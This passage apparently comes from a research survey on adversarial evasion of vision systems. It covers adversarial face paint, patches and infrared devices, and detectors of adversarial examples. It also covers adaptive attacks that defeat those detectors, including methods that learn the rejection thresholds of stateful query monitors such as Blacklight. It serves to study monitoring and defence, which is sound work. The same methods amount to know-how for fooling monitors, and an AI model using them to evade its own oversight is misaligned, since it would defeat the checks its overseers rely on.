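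Li and colleagues then ran their own larger test, using a driving simulator to produce 2,688 images of cars. Some cars were plain, some had non-adversarial paintwork and some had one of five adversarial patterns. The lighting, distance and angle varied, and 126 people rated how natural the cars looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain cars averaged 3.93, and the five attacks averaged between 2.13 and 2.77. The researchers concluded that even the best attack looked far less natural than a clean image.

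However, the cars with innocent paintwork averaged 2.85, just 0.08 above the best attack. A guard who suspected every car that looked as odd as that attack would also suspect many innocent painted cars. How much this helps an evader depends on how common painted cars are. If most cars were plain, both kinds of painted car would stand out, and there would be few enough for a guard to check them all.

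The other four attacks scored clearly lower, at 2.48 or less, including two whose designers had claimed they looked more natural than earlier attacks. Cars looked more natural from further away and in brighter light, so a pattern that looks strange up close might pass at a distance. Changing the viewing conditions improved ratings by up to 35%.

### Three papers from 2026

The 2026 paper *Adversarial Camouflage* returns to visible face paint. The researchers wanted a design that anyone could copy, so they looked for a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that would work on every face. A computer adjusted only the colours, width and angle. They first tested the patterns by adding them to photos with an image generator. The best one cut the average accuracy of ten recognition programs to 26%.

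The effect was much smaller on real faces. Painters applied three patterns to 20 people, and the team took 1,120 photos in five poses and at two distances. The programs' average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the most effective one. Accuracy on that pattern ranged from 49% to 97% across the programs. TransFace, the program the designers had optimised it against, still got 91% right. Two versions of the older FaceNet did worst. Still, several participants reported that they couldn't unlock their phones.

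The paper doesn't measure how noticeable the designs are, but chevrons painted across a face would be easy to notice. The authors acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, wanted a patch that would work on software its designer had never seen. They trained patches on each of eight object-detection programs and tested them on all the others. Every score was below 45, on the same kind of scale as the table above. This is a clear improvement on the realistic patch of 2021, which scored above 50 on two of the programs it wasn't trained on. They also printed patches 24 centimetres square and tested them on people standing between half a metre and a metre and a half from the camera, at angles of up to 30 degrees.

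Their method penalises extreme brightness and abrupt changes in colour, which the paper says preserves a natural look. Nobody rated the results, and the conclusion lists naturalness as still needing work.

The third paper, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compares several patches on three object-detection programs. On one set of photos, the average score was 54 with a grey square, 43 with a naturalistic patch, 32 with an older patch not designed to look natural, and 28 with the team's own patch. This again suggests that making a patch look realistic weakens it, although the patches had been trained on different programs, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The paper illustrates its tests with printed patches but gives no success rates for them and no human ratings.

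### Light that only the camera records

Someone who uses infrared light doesn't need a disguise that looks ordinary, because people nearby see nothing unusual. Zhou and colleagues built a cap with infrared lamps in 2018, but they estimated that the light on the wearer's face was about 50% stronger than sunlight. They therefore tested it on one person, who rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure.

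In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) put a small, low-power laser in a pair of glasses and pointed it at the camera. The camera recorded a bright spot with a blur around it, which changed how the software read the face. With too little light, the software could still recognise the wearer, and with too much it found no face at all, which would keep a security gate shut. When five wearers tried 190 power settings, on average only 18 hid the wearer's identity. The researchers then developed a way to predict good settings.

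The researchers claim the attack is stealthy because people can't see infrared. But by the paper's own figures, one of the two lasers it names emits light just inside the visible range. They also assume that the wearer's face is within 60 centimetres of the camera and that usually no human is watching the system. Anyone watching the video would see the spot, as with the cap.

### The reply from the first view

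Someone who thinks that evasion leaves detectable traces could answer that almost all of this evidence comes from small tests in favourable conditions. Guetta and colleagues tested 20 young adults in one corridor. Hu and colleagues tested their printed shirt on one person, about two metres from the camera. The software found someone in an ordinary shirt every time, but it found the person in the printed shirt in 24% of cases in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway and about 44% outdoors.

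Small changes in conditions can make a realistic patch ineffective. One of Hu's patches brought the score down to 9 when it faced the camera directly. When the researchers added rotation, blur, creases and partial obstruction to the images, the score rose to 63, about the same as for a plain grey square in undisturbed images. Training the patch to withstand these disturbances lowered the score only to 60. Making the patch smaller relative to the wearer also weakened it.

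These results show that the evasion often fails, but not that it leaves a trace. If the makeup doesn't work, the software recognises the wearer, and the operators see a wanted person wearing makeup, with no particular reason to think it was meant to fool them. The first view also has to assume that an evader who wants to succeed reliably must make the pattern larger or stronger, and that stronger patterns tend to look stranger. Hu's results support that assumption for patches, but it remains untested for makeup because nobody has measured how odd the makeup looks.

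If someone keeps the recordings, later software may also detect evasion that worked at the time. Harvey's original looks stopped being useful once security systems replaced Viola-Jones, between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey has advised against wearing them since. The laser study by Wang and colleagues tested this directly. An earlier team had built glasses with infrared lamps that stopped the software of their day from finding a face. Wang and colleagues ran the pictures from that team's paper through two current programs, and both found the faces.

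## Detectors against evaders who know about them

Checking old recordings with a better detector helps only if an altered image contains traces it can find. One view is that it does, because alterations that fool a model differ from ordinary variation in ways a detector can learn. Another is that detectors learn the habits of evaders who weren't trying to hide from them, and an evader who knows about the detector can drop those habits.

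Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on image files, where an evader can change any pixel. Like the work on glasses and patches, their papers don't discuss AI oversight.

### Three early detectors

In early 2017, three groups published detectors based on much the same idea. Gong, Wang and Ku described the simplest in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017). They used a quick standard method to make an altered copy of every image in a collection, then trained a second network to tell the copies from the originals. This network was right more than 99% of the time. When they altered the copies again to get past the detector, it still flagged nearly all of them.

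The researchers could easily do the reverse, making small changes to ordinary images so that the detector flagged nearly all of them as attacks too. They didn't consider this a problem because their aim was to block attacks, but someone could use the same method to overwhelm an operator with false alarms.

The detector had also learned a narrow signature. The method for altering images has a setting that limits how much it can change each pixel. A detector trained on colour photographs altered at a setting of 0.03 caught 99.97% of the images made at that setting and all of those made at larger settings, but 0.3% of those made at 0.01. It also did poorly on images altered by a different method.

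Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached their detector to the inside of the classifier. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the detector read the values at one of these layers instead of the pixels. On small colour photographs, its accuracy was above 80% against every attack that pushed the classifier's own accuracy below 30%. (Guessing would give 50%, since half of the test images were altered.)

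They also simulated an adaptive evader, who looks for the alteration that maximises

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

J_cls is large when the classifier is wrong, and J_det is large when the detector classifies the image as ordinary. The weight σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the classifier got fewer than 30% of the images right and the detector did little better than guessing. Retraining the detector on attacks of this kind brought its accuracy back above 70% for every σ tested.

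Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) proposed two methods in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. The first statistically compares a batch of suspect inputs with a batch of ordinary ones to estimate whether both came from the same source. For one common attack, the test reliably detected batches of 50 altered digits. A subtler attack required batches of 100, and another, which changed about one pixel per image, went undetected even in batches of 500. Because the test detects a trace across many inputs, it can't identify which images were altered.

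To do that, they added an eleventh answer, "adversarial", to the ten that a classifier of handwritten digits normally chooses from. The classifier caught more than 99% of the digits altered by one method and 84% of those altered by another, while flagging about 0.5% of ordinary digits.

All three groups assumed that altered images carry some regular mark. Grosse and colleagues made the strongest claim, that adversarial examples must differ statistically from ordinary data "by definition". They reasoned that if altered pictures of a 3 followed the same distribution as the pictures of a 3 in the training data, the classifier would label them correctly, as it does the training pictures. It mislabels them, so the distributions must differ. They concluded that an arms race between evaders and defenders was not inevitable.

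This argument compares altered 3s with ordinary 3s, but the detector is not given the correct digit. A program that could reliably identify the digit, even in altered pictures, would not need a detector. The argument also does not show how large the difference is or how many images it would take to find it.

### What aware evaders achieved

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including those of all three groups, and attacked them with a stronger method. For each image x, a computer searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

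‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the square of the straight-line distance between the two images, so minimizing it keeps the alteration small. The second, ℓ, is low when the classifier gives the wrong label the evader wants, and c sets the balance between the two terms. To get past a detector as well, they often combined it with the classifier into a single function that outputs "adversarial" whenever the detector would raise an alarm. The search then runs as before, with one more label to avoid.

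On handwritten digits, when the evader didn't know about the detector, the classifier with the extra answer caught 98.5% of attempts and Gong's detector was 98% accurate. But an evader with full access to either one succeeded every time. The average distance from the original image rose from 2.05 with no detector to 2.26 against the classifier with the extra answer and 2.31 against Gong's detector. On colour photographs, the rise was under 5%.

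Metzen's detector relied partly on signs of crude attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests against evaders who didn't know about the detector, it caught 99% of images made with quick, simple methods. With a stronger method, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Evaders who knew about the detector beat it completely. They had to change the images 34% more (a distance of 0.227 from the originals, up from 0.169), but the results still looked identical to the originals.

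One of the other detectors relied on a quirk of the test data. It could spot altered digits because they used certain patterns of pixels that ordinary digits hardly use. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the pictures, where pixels are almost always exactly zero because each digit sits in the middle of a black square. Typical attacks make those pixels very slightly brighter, but an evader can avoid the patterns that the detector checks. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, which have no black border.

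The statistical test did no better against the stronger attack. It raised no alarm over a batch of 100 altered digits, or over altered versions of all 10,000 colour photographs in the test set, even though the evader hadn't tried to avoid it. This is bad news for monitoring that pools many cases, although it shows only that one test failed. In theory the test always finds a difference if there is one, but the exact version takes too long to compute, so researchers use an approximation.

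Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". This supports the second view, at least for images and the detectors available in 2017.

### The price of hiding

The same results also support a weaker form of the first view. Nearly every detector forced evaders who knew about it to change the image more. Carlini and Wagner measured this extra change and found that it was small for most detectors, but not for two of them.

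One of the two detectors compares an image's values in the classifier's last inner layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if it looks untypical. To get past it, evaders had to raise the average distance between altered and original digits from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice something wrong. The detector was useless on colour photographs, where the altered image scored as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

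The other detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off. An ordinary image should keep the same label, while the label of an altered one tends to change between runs. When the evader didn't know about it, this detector caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered colour photographs.

Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade the detector failed even though they knew about it, and it still caught 60% of their images. They then searched for an image that would fool many random versions of the classifier at once, and 98% of attempts succeeded. The average distance on digits rose to 3.68, close to the level people can see. On colour photographs it grew about fivefold, but the alterations were still invisible.

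A detector can easily look stronger than it is. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their failed first attempt, they would have reported a detector that withstands most evaders who know about it. Gong's group had stopped at a similar point, when their second round of alterations failed.

The fivefold increase shows that a detector may force evaders to alter an image much more and still leave nothing an onlooker would see. A colour photograph gave evaders plenty of room for larger changes that people wouldn't notice, while a plain digit on a black background gave them far less. So a detector can make evasion conspicuous, but only if evaders were already close to the limit of what people would overlook.

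### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is closely linked to making classifiers that can't be fooled by them. Many researchers had turned to detection because it looked easier, since a detector only has to notice an alteration, without working out what the original image showed.

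Take a program that either labels an image or rejects it as suspicious. It is robust at distance ε (epsilon) for an ordinary image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects that version or still labels it correctly. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that gives every image a label:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
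2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives that image.

Suppose x̂ is an altered version of x, at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x̂ in step 1, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If not, the search in step 2 will find something, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂.

The search may find another image x′ first. But x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. The detector correctly labels everything it accepts within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct and the new classifier is robust at ε/2.

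Engineers use the same reasoning for messages sent over a noisy line. Suppose a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn 000 into 111 or 111 into 000. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what arrived. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

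The search in step 2 would take far too long for a neural network, so nobody could use this classifier in practice. Tramèr offers it as a way to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. A shortage of data, rather than of computing time, seems to limit the best robust classifiers, and the construction needs no extra data. If a detector implies a classifier, even a very slow one, that is far better than any that exists, then either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or its designers' claim is wrong.

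Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers much better than the best of the time. The results for one 2019 detector amount to 75% accuracy on colour photographs under attacks that alter the image by a distance of up to 2.9. They imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best real classifier reached 30%. Another group claimed good results on digits for alterations so large that an evader could usually have swapped in a genuine image of a different digit. Most of the 14 groups had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

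Researchers can prove a minimum level of robustness for some programs, and the results for those programs closely match the theorem. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of colour photographs at a certain distance, and one detector was provably robust on 37% at twice that distance.

The theorem covers only alterations within a fixed distance, and the measure of distance must satisfy the rule above, that two steps of ε/2 never take you further than ε. Tramèr points out that the usual way of measuring an adversarial patch breaks this rule, so the result doesn't extend to patches. The theorem also covers only what a program can detect from a single image, so a second camera, a record of earlier attempts or a comparison across thousands of cases could still reveal an evader.

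The theorem also doesn't rule out modest detectors. A detector that holds up on 40% of images implies a classifier that does the same at half the distance, and such a classifier would not be surprising.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Carlini and Wagner asked designers of detectors to show that an evader who knows the design still fails. Testing a defence against an evader who specifically targets it is called adaptive evaluation. Carlini and Wagner also asked designers to report false-alarm rates alongside detection rates, test on more than one kind of image, and publish code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors they studied had not released their code.

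For years, most defences failed against attackers who knew about them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and that another team then broke all thirteen it examined from 2018 to 2020. Some of these defences were not detectors. The paper finds that no current defence is satisfactory across the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

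Some old results also looked better than they were because nobody had counted false alarms. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) revisits a detector featured prominently at a 2018 conference. Its designers tested it only on altered images, so they could not measure how often it flagged unaltered ones. The paper also presents altered images that the detector misses.

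Tests of some new detectors now include adaptive attacks, which target the detector as well as the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) counts the attacks that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. In *GraphRectify* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a detector on attacks that targeted only the classifier, but used four attacks that targeted both for the final test.

The same two researchers published a more direct test in November. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start with a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, and leave the original unchanged. They train the verifier on images altered to fool both networks, so that it learns to recover the correct label. When a new image x arrives, the classifier chooses a label ŷ, and the verifier computes its own probability p that this label is right. The suspicion score is

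A(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x)

They set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of ordinary images exceed it. They then attacked the verifier and four standard detectors, tailoring each attack to its target. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector.

| Detector | Small colour photos | House numbers | Third photo collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in its top label | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
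| Score from all the classifier's outputs | 99.3 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| Distance from typical inner-layer values | 100 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Detector trained on inner-layer values | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Verifier | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Verifier, different limit on alterations | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |

The four standard detectors failed almost completely, nine years after Carlini and Wagner's paper. The verifier caught more than four in ten attacks by evaders who had full access to it, because it had been trained on attacks aimed at itself. In a comparison, 99.8% of attacks got through without that training, compared with 53.8% with it.

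Tramèr's check also allows this result. On the small colour photographs, the verifier held up on fewer than half of the images, while existing classifiers had already reached about 79% at half the distance by 2022.

On those photographs, an alarm from the verifier multiplies the odds of an attack by almost 8, compared with about 1.4 for a guard who judges eyeglasses by eye. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 130 would be correct. The verifier could be useful as a first filter, but not as grounds for accusing anyone.

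The last row is less encouraging. The researchers had trained the verifier on attacks that limit the change to any single pixel. When they instead limited the straight-line distance from the original image, about 95% of attacks got past the verifier on two of the three collections. Gong's detector had a similar weakness in 2017. Part of the gap may be because the new limit allowed larger changes. It was a distance of 3.0, while the old limit allows at most about 1.7 on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

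On the small colour photographs, the evaders overshot, and their altered images usually got lower suspicion scores than ordinary ones. The four standard detectors gave the altered image the higher score in at most about 3% of random pairs of one altered and one ordinary image. An operator could exploit this trace by also flagging images with unusually low scores.

That would probably work only until evaders heard about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector that looks for atypical images, their search already stopped improving an image's score once the image was as typical as the median training image.

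### How much would an evader really know?

Defenders can reply that almost all of these tests assume an unrealistically strong evader. Metzen and colleagues pointed out that users often have to see a classifier's output, whereas a detector's output normally stays inside the system. An evader with the detector's parameters is therefore a much stronger opponent than one who can only use the classifier. After others broke their approach, Grosse and colleagues added a note replying that the successful attacks take more computation.

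Some detectors exploit an evader's ignorance. Someone who can't see inside a model has to learn about it by submitting many similar images, which leaves a trace in the record of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that remembers earlier queries. In its tests, an adaptive attack still succeeded, but only by adding so much noise that, according to the paper, the attack was pointless. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need about as much noise. There is reason for caution here, because the first attack on the detector with random parts switched off failed, but a better search later succeeded.

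Carlini and Wagner also tested partial knowledge by giving the evader half of the training data to build a practice copy of the whole system, including the classifier. This kind of evader succeeded in 98% of attempts, both against the classifier with the extra answer and with no detector at all. The detector raised the average distance by just 4%, from 5.1 to 5.3.

Both distances are far above 2.05, which was enough for an evader with full access to the classifier. They are also above 3.81, the distance at which people begin to notice changes to digits, so by that standard many of these images should have looked wrong. Secrecy made evasion easier to notice, but nearly all of that effect came from hiding the classifier.

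Carlini and Wagner tested a detector of Metzen's design, keeping only the detector secret from the attacker. Without any extra effort, 84% of attempts on images of digits got past it. Increasing the alteration by 28% raised this to 98%, and Carlini and Wagner judged the images still indistinguishable from the originals.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines defences for systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. One layer consisted of detectors with fixed, published thresholds, and an attacker could defeat it just by reading the specification.

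The defenders' reply is strongest when the evader doesn't know there is a detector. In 2017, the extra answer stopped almost every attempt by such evaders, but almost none by evaders who knew its design and had trained a copy. The two groups made alterations of different sizes, so the comparison isn't exact. But keeping this detector's parameters secret helped much less than keeping evaders unaware of it.

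## The case that it depends on what the monitor knows and the evader does not

According to the third view, evasion leaves detectable traces when the monitor has information the evader can't see, or applies several tests that no single attempt can pass at once. The monitor may hide its detector's parameters, a second program that judges the same scene, a record of the evader's earlier attempts, or a weakness that its operators planted.

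Hidden information stops helping the monitor once the evader learns it, but tests that really conflict keep working even against an evader who knows about all of them. The evidence again comes from papers on cameras and image classifiers that don't discuss AI oversight.

This view could easily become unfalsifiable, because whenever a detector fails, the view's supporters can say that the evader must have known too much. For the view to be worth testing, they have to specify in advance which information matters.

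A hidden test also has to be one that evaders tend to fail. If a share q of the attempts that pass all the known tests would also pass any one hidden test, then a share qᵏ would pass k independent hidden tests. For the secret detector that Carlini and Wagner tried on digits, q was 84% without any extra effort by the evader. Five independent tests of that quality would still let 42% of those attempts through. If each test flagged 1% of ordinary cases, together they would flag almost 5%.

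### Two programs that judge the same scene

A self-driving car may run several programs on each camera image. Object-detection software draws a box around every object it finds, and segmentation software traces each object's outline. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that compares the two. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap enough. The consistency score for an image works out as

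C = 2m / (d + s)

where d is the number of objects the object-detection software finds, s is the number the segmentation software finds, and m is the number of matches. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is too low.

The researchers took 1,000 driving images and altered them to fool each of 11 programs in turn. They then tested all 30 ways of pairing object-detection software with segmentation software. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. Every pair scored above 85%, most scored above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

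The best pairs were programs with similar designs, although one might expect very different programs to work better together, because an alteration designed for one would not affect the other. In these pairs, an alteration aimed at one program usually fooled the other too, but the two then reported different numbers of false objects, with different sizes and labels.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also printed a stop sign with an adversarial pattern and drove a test car towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the object-detection software missed the sign but the segmentation software found it. The detector, which was not connected to the car's controls, logged the disagreement. The result fits the third view well, but the pattern's designers had tried to fool only the object-detection software.

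An evader who knows about the comparison would try to fool both programs in the same way. The researchers simulated this by rewarding alterations that made the two outputs agree. In one test, ordinary images had an average consistency score of 0.91. The average fell to 0.10 or less for alterations aimed at a single program, 0.34 for those aimed at both, and 0.52 for those that also aimed for agreement. Aiming for agreement made the alterations slightly less damaging to each program's accuracy. Even when agreement had almost all the weight in the search, the AUC was still 95%.

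The gap between that and 99.9% is large in practice. If the scores of ordinary and altered images both followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 99.9% would catch about 98% of altered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUC of 95% would catch about half. The researchers also think their simulated attack could be improved, and better searches have often beaten detectors more effectively than first attempts did.

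The simulated evaders also tried to cause as many errors as possible, which makes them easy to catch. Someone who wants to hide one pedestrian would cause fewer errors. Suppose both programs find the same 20 objects, and the evader then hides one from the object-detection software only. Then m is 19, d is 19 and s is 20, so the score is 38/39, or about 0.97, which is higher than the average for ordinary images in the test above. If the only object were a stop sign and the evader hid it, the score would drop to zero.

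If an operator instead raised an alarm over any single object that only one program finds, almost every busy street would set it off, because a score of 0.91 means that about 9% of the objects reported in ordinary images have no match.

### Covering the patch

An adversarial patch has to do all its work from one small area, so covering that area should undo it. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit mention PatchCleanser, a method from 2022 that uses this idea twice over. Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign:

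1. The program covers one area of the image, runs the classifier, and repeats this for every other area.
2. Most of the covered copies still show the sticker and get the label "speed limit". A copy in which the cover hides the sticker gets the label "stop sign".
3. The program takes the copy that disagreed and covers a second area as well, again trying each area in turn. If the first cover hid the sticker, the label should stay "stop sign" every time.

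Step 3 is there because a cover can also change the label of an ordinary image by hiding something important. When that happens, the new label is less likely to stay the same under every choice of second cover.

Even an evader who knows all of this can't make the patch work while something covers it. The evader could instead use a patch too large for the covers to hide. Responding with larger covers would hide more of the scene and make ordinary images harder to classify, but a larger patch is also more conspicuous.

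Other methods look for the patch and then remove it. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) lists several from 2022 and 2023, including one that blanks out the patch and one that looks for areas where the pixels are unusually unpredictable. A patch that looks like a picture of a dog should be harder to find by its pixels, because they vary much as they do in any photograph. The resemblance should help little against PatchCleanser, which checks how an area affects the label, not how it looks. Nobody has tested that prediction in the work described here.

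### Attacks that a detector hasn't met before

Secrecy can also help the evader, who knows what the patch looks like while the monitor may not. Kumar and Agarwal added ten existing patches to thousands of photographs and trained detectors to tell the patched photographs from clean ones. The best detector was right about 99% of the time when the test images contained the same patch as the training images. When they contained the other nine patches, the best average accuracy was 80% on one collection of photographs and 77% on another.

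The detector that did best on familiar patches was among those that lost the most accuracy on new ones. The researchers warn that high accuracy on familiar patches can give a "false sense of security". They report accuracy without separating missed patches from false alarms. If the two error rates were equal, a detector with 80% accuracy would flag a fifth of clean images, far too many for most uses.

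A detector's accuracy also depended on which patch it had trained on. On one collection, training on the best single patch gave 86% accuracy on the other patches, while training on the worst gave 73%. Adding random speckle like that from a poor camera cut accuracy by another five or six percentage points.

In a much larger test on faces, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated 82 programs from 45 developers, all designed to detect disguises and other tricks in front of a camera (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). All were meant to detect impersonation, and 27 were also meant to detect dodging, which NIST calls evasion.

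NIST used nine publicly documented types of attack but didn't tell developers which ones, so that they couldn't tune their programs to the test. Even afterwards, it described only the three types that several developers could detect well: flexible silicone masks, protective face masks, and a photo or tablet held up to the camera. The secrecy was therefore aimed at developers, not evaders. NIST also used archived images, so no evader could adapt to a particular program.

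The table gives the share of evasion attempts caught when programs flagged 1% of ordinary photos, rounded to whole percentages. The second column uses whichever program did best in each row. The third uses one program from Kakao Brain in every row, as an operator who bought a single product would have to. For the last column, NIST added the scores of four programs, including Kakao Brain's.

| Attack | Best program for this attack | Kakao Brain's program | Four programs combined |
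|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 87 | 87 | 94 |
| Type 2 (undisclosed) | 88 | 88 | 99 |
| Silicone mask | 95 | 43 | 99 |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 38 | 18 | 74 |
| Type 5 (undisclosed) | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Protective face mask | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 86 | 86 | 98 |
| Photo or tablet | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Photo or tablet, zoomed in | 94 | 88 | 85 |
| Type 9 (undisclosed) | 95 | 89 | 100 |

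No single program detected every type of attack well. Kakao Brain's caught every type 5 attack but fewer than half of the silicone masks. Combining four programs usually helped, because one could score an attack highly when another missed it. The largest gain was on type 4, where the detection rate rose from 38% to 74%. On type 5, the combination did slightly worse than Kakao Brain's program alone, probably because weaker programs diluted its score. One of them had caught only 18% of these attacks.

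These rates are high enough to be useful. If one person in 1,000 is an evader and the detection rate is 99%, about one alarm in 11 is correct. For the verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested on altered photographs, the figure was about one in 130, but they tested it against adaptive evaders, which NIST did not do.

The last two rows for photos and tablets suggest how much an adaptive evader might gain. The zoomed pictures were identical except that they left out the edge of the photo or tablet and the person's hands. This reduced the combined detection rate from nearly 100% to 85%, so the programs had partly relied on these signs of a careless attempt.

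The result for protective masks also needs careful interpretation, because many people wear surgical masks for their health and an alarm shows only that something covers the face, not why.

Ngan and colleagues also compared single photos with video from the same session. With video, Kakao Brain's program missed 4% of evasion attempts instead of 11%, but several other programs did worse. NIST left out methods that give the monitor more than ordinary pictures, such as depth sensors, infrared light, or asking the person to blink or turn their head. If the third view is right, these methods should help most, since a printed photo can't respond to such requests.

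### Remembering earlier attempts

Every detector so far in this section looks for a trace in the finished attempt, but preparing an attempt can leave traces too. An evader who can't see inside a classifier has to send it an image, note the answer, change the image a little and try again, often thousands of times. Most of these queries don't yet fool the classifier. *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that most detectors of adversarial examples therefore can't be used on these queries, because they are designed for finished examples. But the queries are suspiciously similar to one another, and a monitor that stores them can detect the similarity.

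Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor of this kind. It stores a short numerical summary of every image each customer sends to an online classifier. When a new image arrives, the monitor finds the 50 most similar images that customer sent earlier and raises an alarm if their average distance from the new one is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images, sent in random order, would cause an alarm.

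Two standard attacks succeeded every time. One needed about 14,700 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, while the other needed about 325,000 and set off 6,377. In both cases, that is one alarm for every 51 queries. The monitor clears its memory after each alarm and needs 50 earlier images before it can raise another, so it detected the attacks almost as quickly as its design allowed.

The finished image still fools the classifier, but the operator can close an account after each alarm from the monitor, so the evader would need hundreds of accounts to make one adversarial example. The researchers also tried disguising the queries by changing their brightness, rotating them or using a neural network to vary them. Each disguised attack still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

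Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, considered an evader who can open new accounts cheaply. Their monitor compares each query with those of all users and rejects it if it is too similar to an earlier one. To do this quickly, it reduces each image to a fingerprint:

1. It rounds the colour values coarsely, so that most tiny alterations disappear.
2. It lists the values in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring ones. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 such runs.
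3. It turns each run into a number with a scrambling function that also uses a secret random value, and keeps the 50 largest numbers.

If more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of an earlier image, the monitor rejects the query. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so nearly identical images have nearly identical fingerprints. An evader can't work out which runs matter without the secret value.

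Blacklight flagged under 0.1% of ordinary images and detected all five attacks tested, usually within two to six queries. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight erases its memory and picks a new secret value regularly, for example once a day. An evader could stop after each rejection and wait for the next reset, but the fastest such attack would have taken about three years.

Li and colleagues also found two ways for an evader to leave fewer traces. One is to practice with fewer queries. When the researchers cut the attacks down to ten queries, to imitate much more efficient evaders, the detection rate fell to 48% for one attack and 31% for another. The other is to make more visible alterations, which lets the queries differ more from one another. With four times the usual limit on alterations, Blacklight detected two of the attacks only 40% of the time.

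An evader who practises on another system leaves no practice queries for this kind of monitor to store. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their method can't detect attacks prepared offline on a similar model, which is a large gap. Guetta and colleagues, for instance, chose their participants' makeup using a stand-in for the airport's software, so a record of queries to the real system would have contained none of the preparation.

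### Learning from rejections

According to Blacklight, evading its detector would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. A finished adversarial example must look almost the same as the original image, so the evader has to send similar images at some point. This seemed to conflict with the need to make every query different to avoid detection.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that an evader can learn to get past monitors that reject queries too similar to earlier ones. By watching which queries get through, the evader can learn how different they have to be and search in steps of about that size. The researchers improved six attacks in this way and tested them against four monitors, including Blacklight and the 2019 design. Earlier attacks had succeeded almost 0% of the time against the best of these monitors.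 The improved attacks succeeded against it almost 100% of the time on several datasets, with a practical number of queries.

The evader in these tests didn't need to know which monitor was in use, whether there was one, or what Blacklight's secret value was. The secret value hides which runs of pixels go into a fingerprint, but the evader only had to learn roughly how different two images must be to pass the monitor. Passing the monitor also conflicted less with searching than it seemed to, because images can be different enough to pass and still similar enough to guide a search.

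An operator could respond by treating less similar images as matches. This catches more of the careful evaders but also rejects more honest users whose images are alike, such as someone who sends several photos of the same car. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed this trade-off mathematically and derived upper limits on the detection rate. Feng and colleagues tried several changes to the monitors, and their attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

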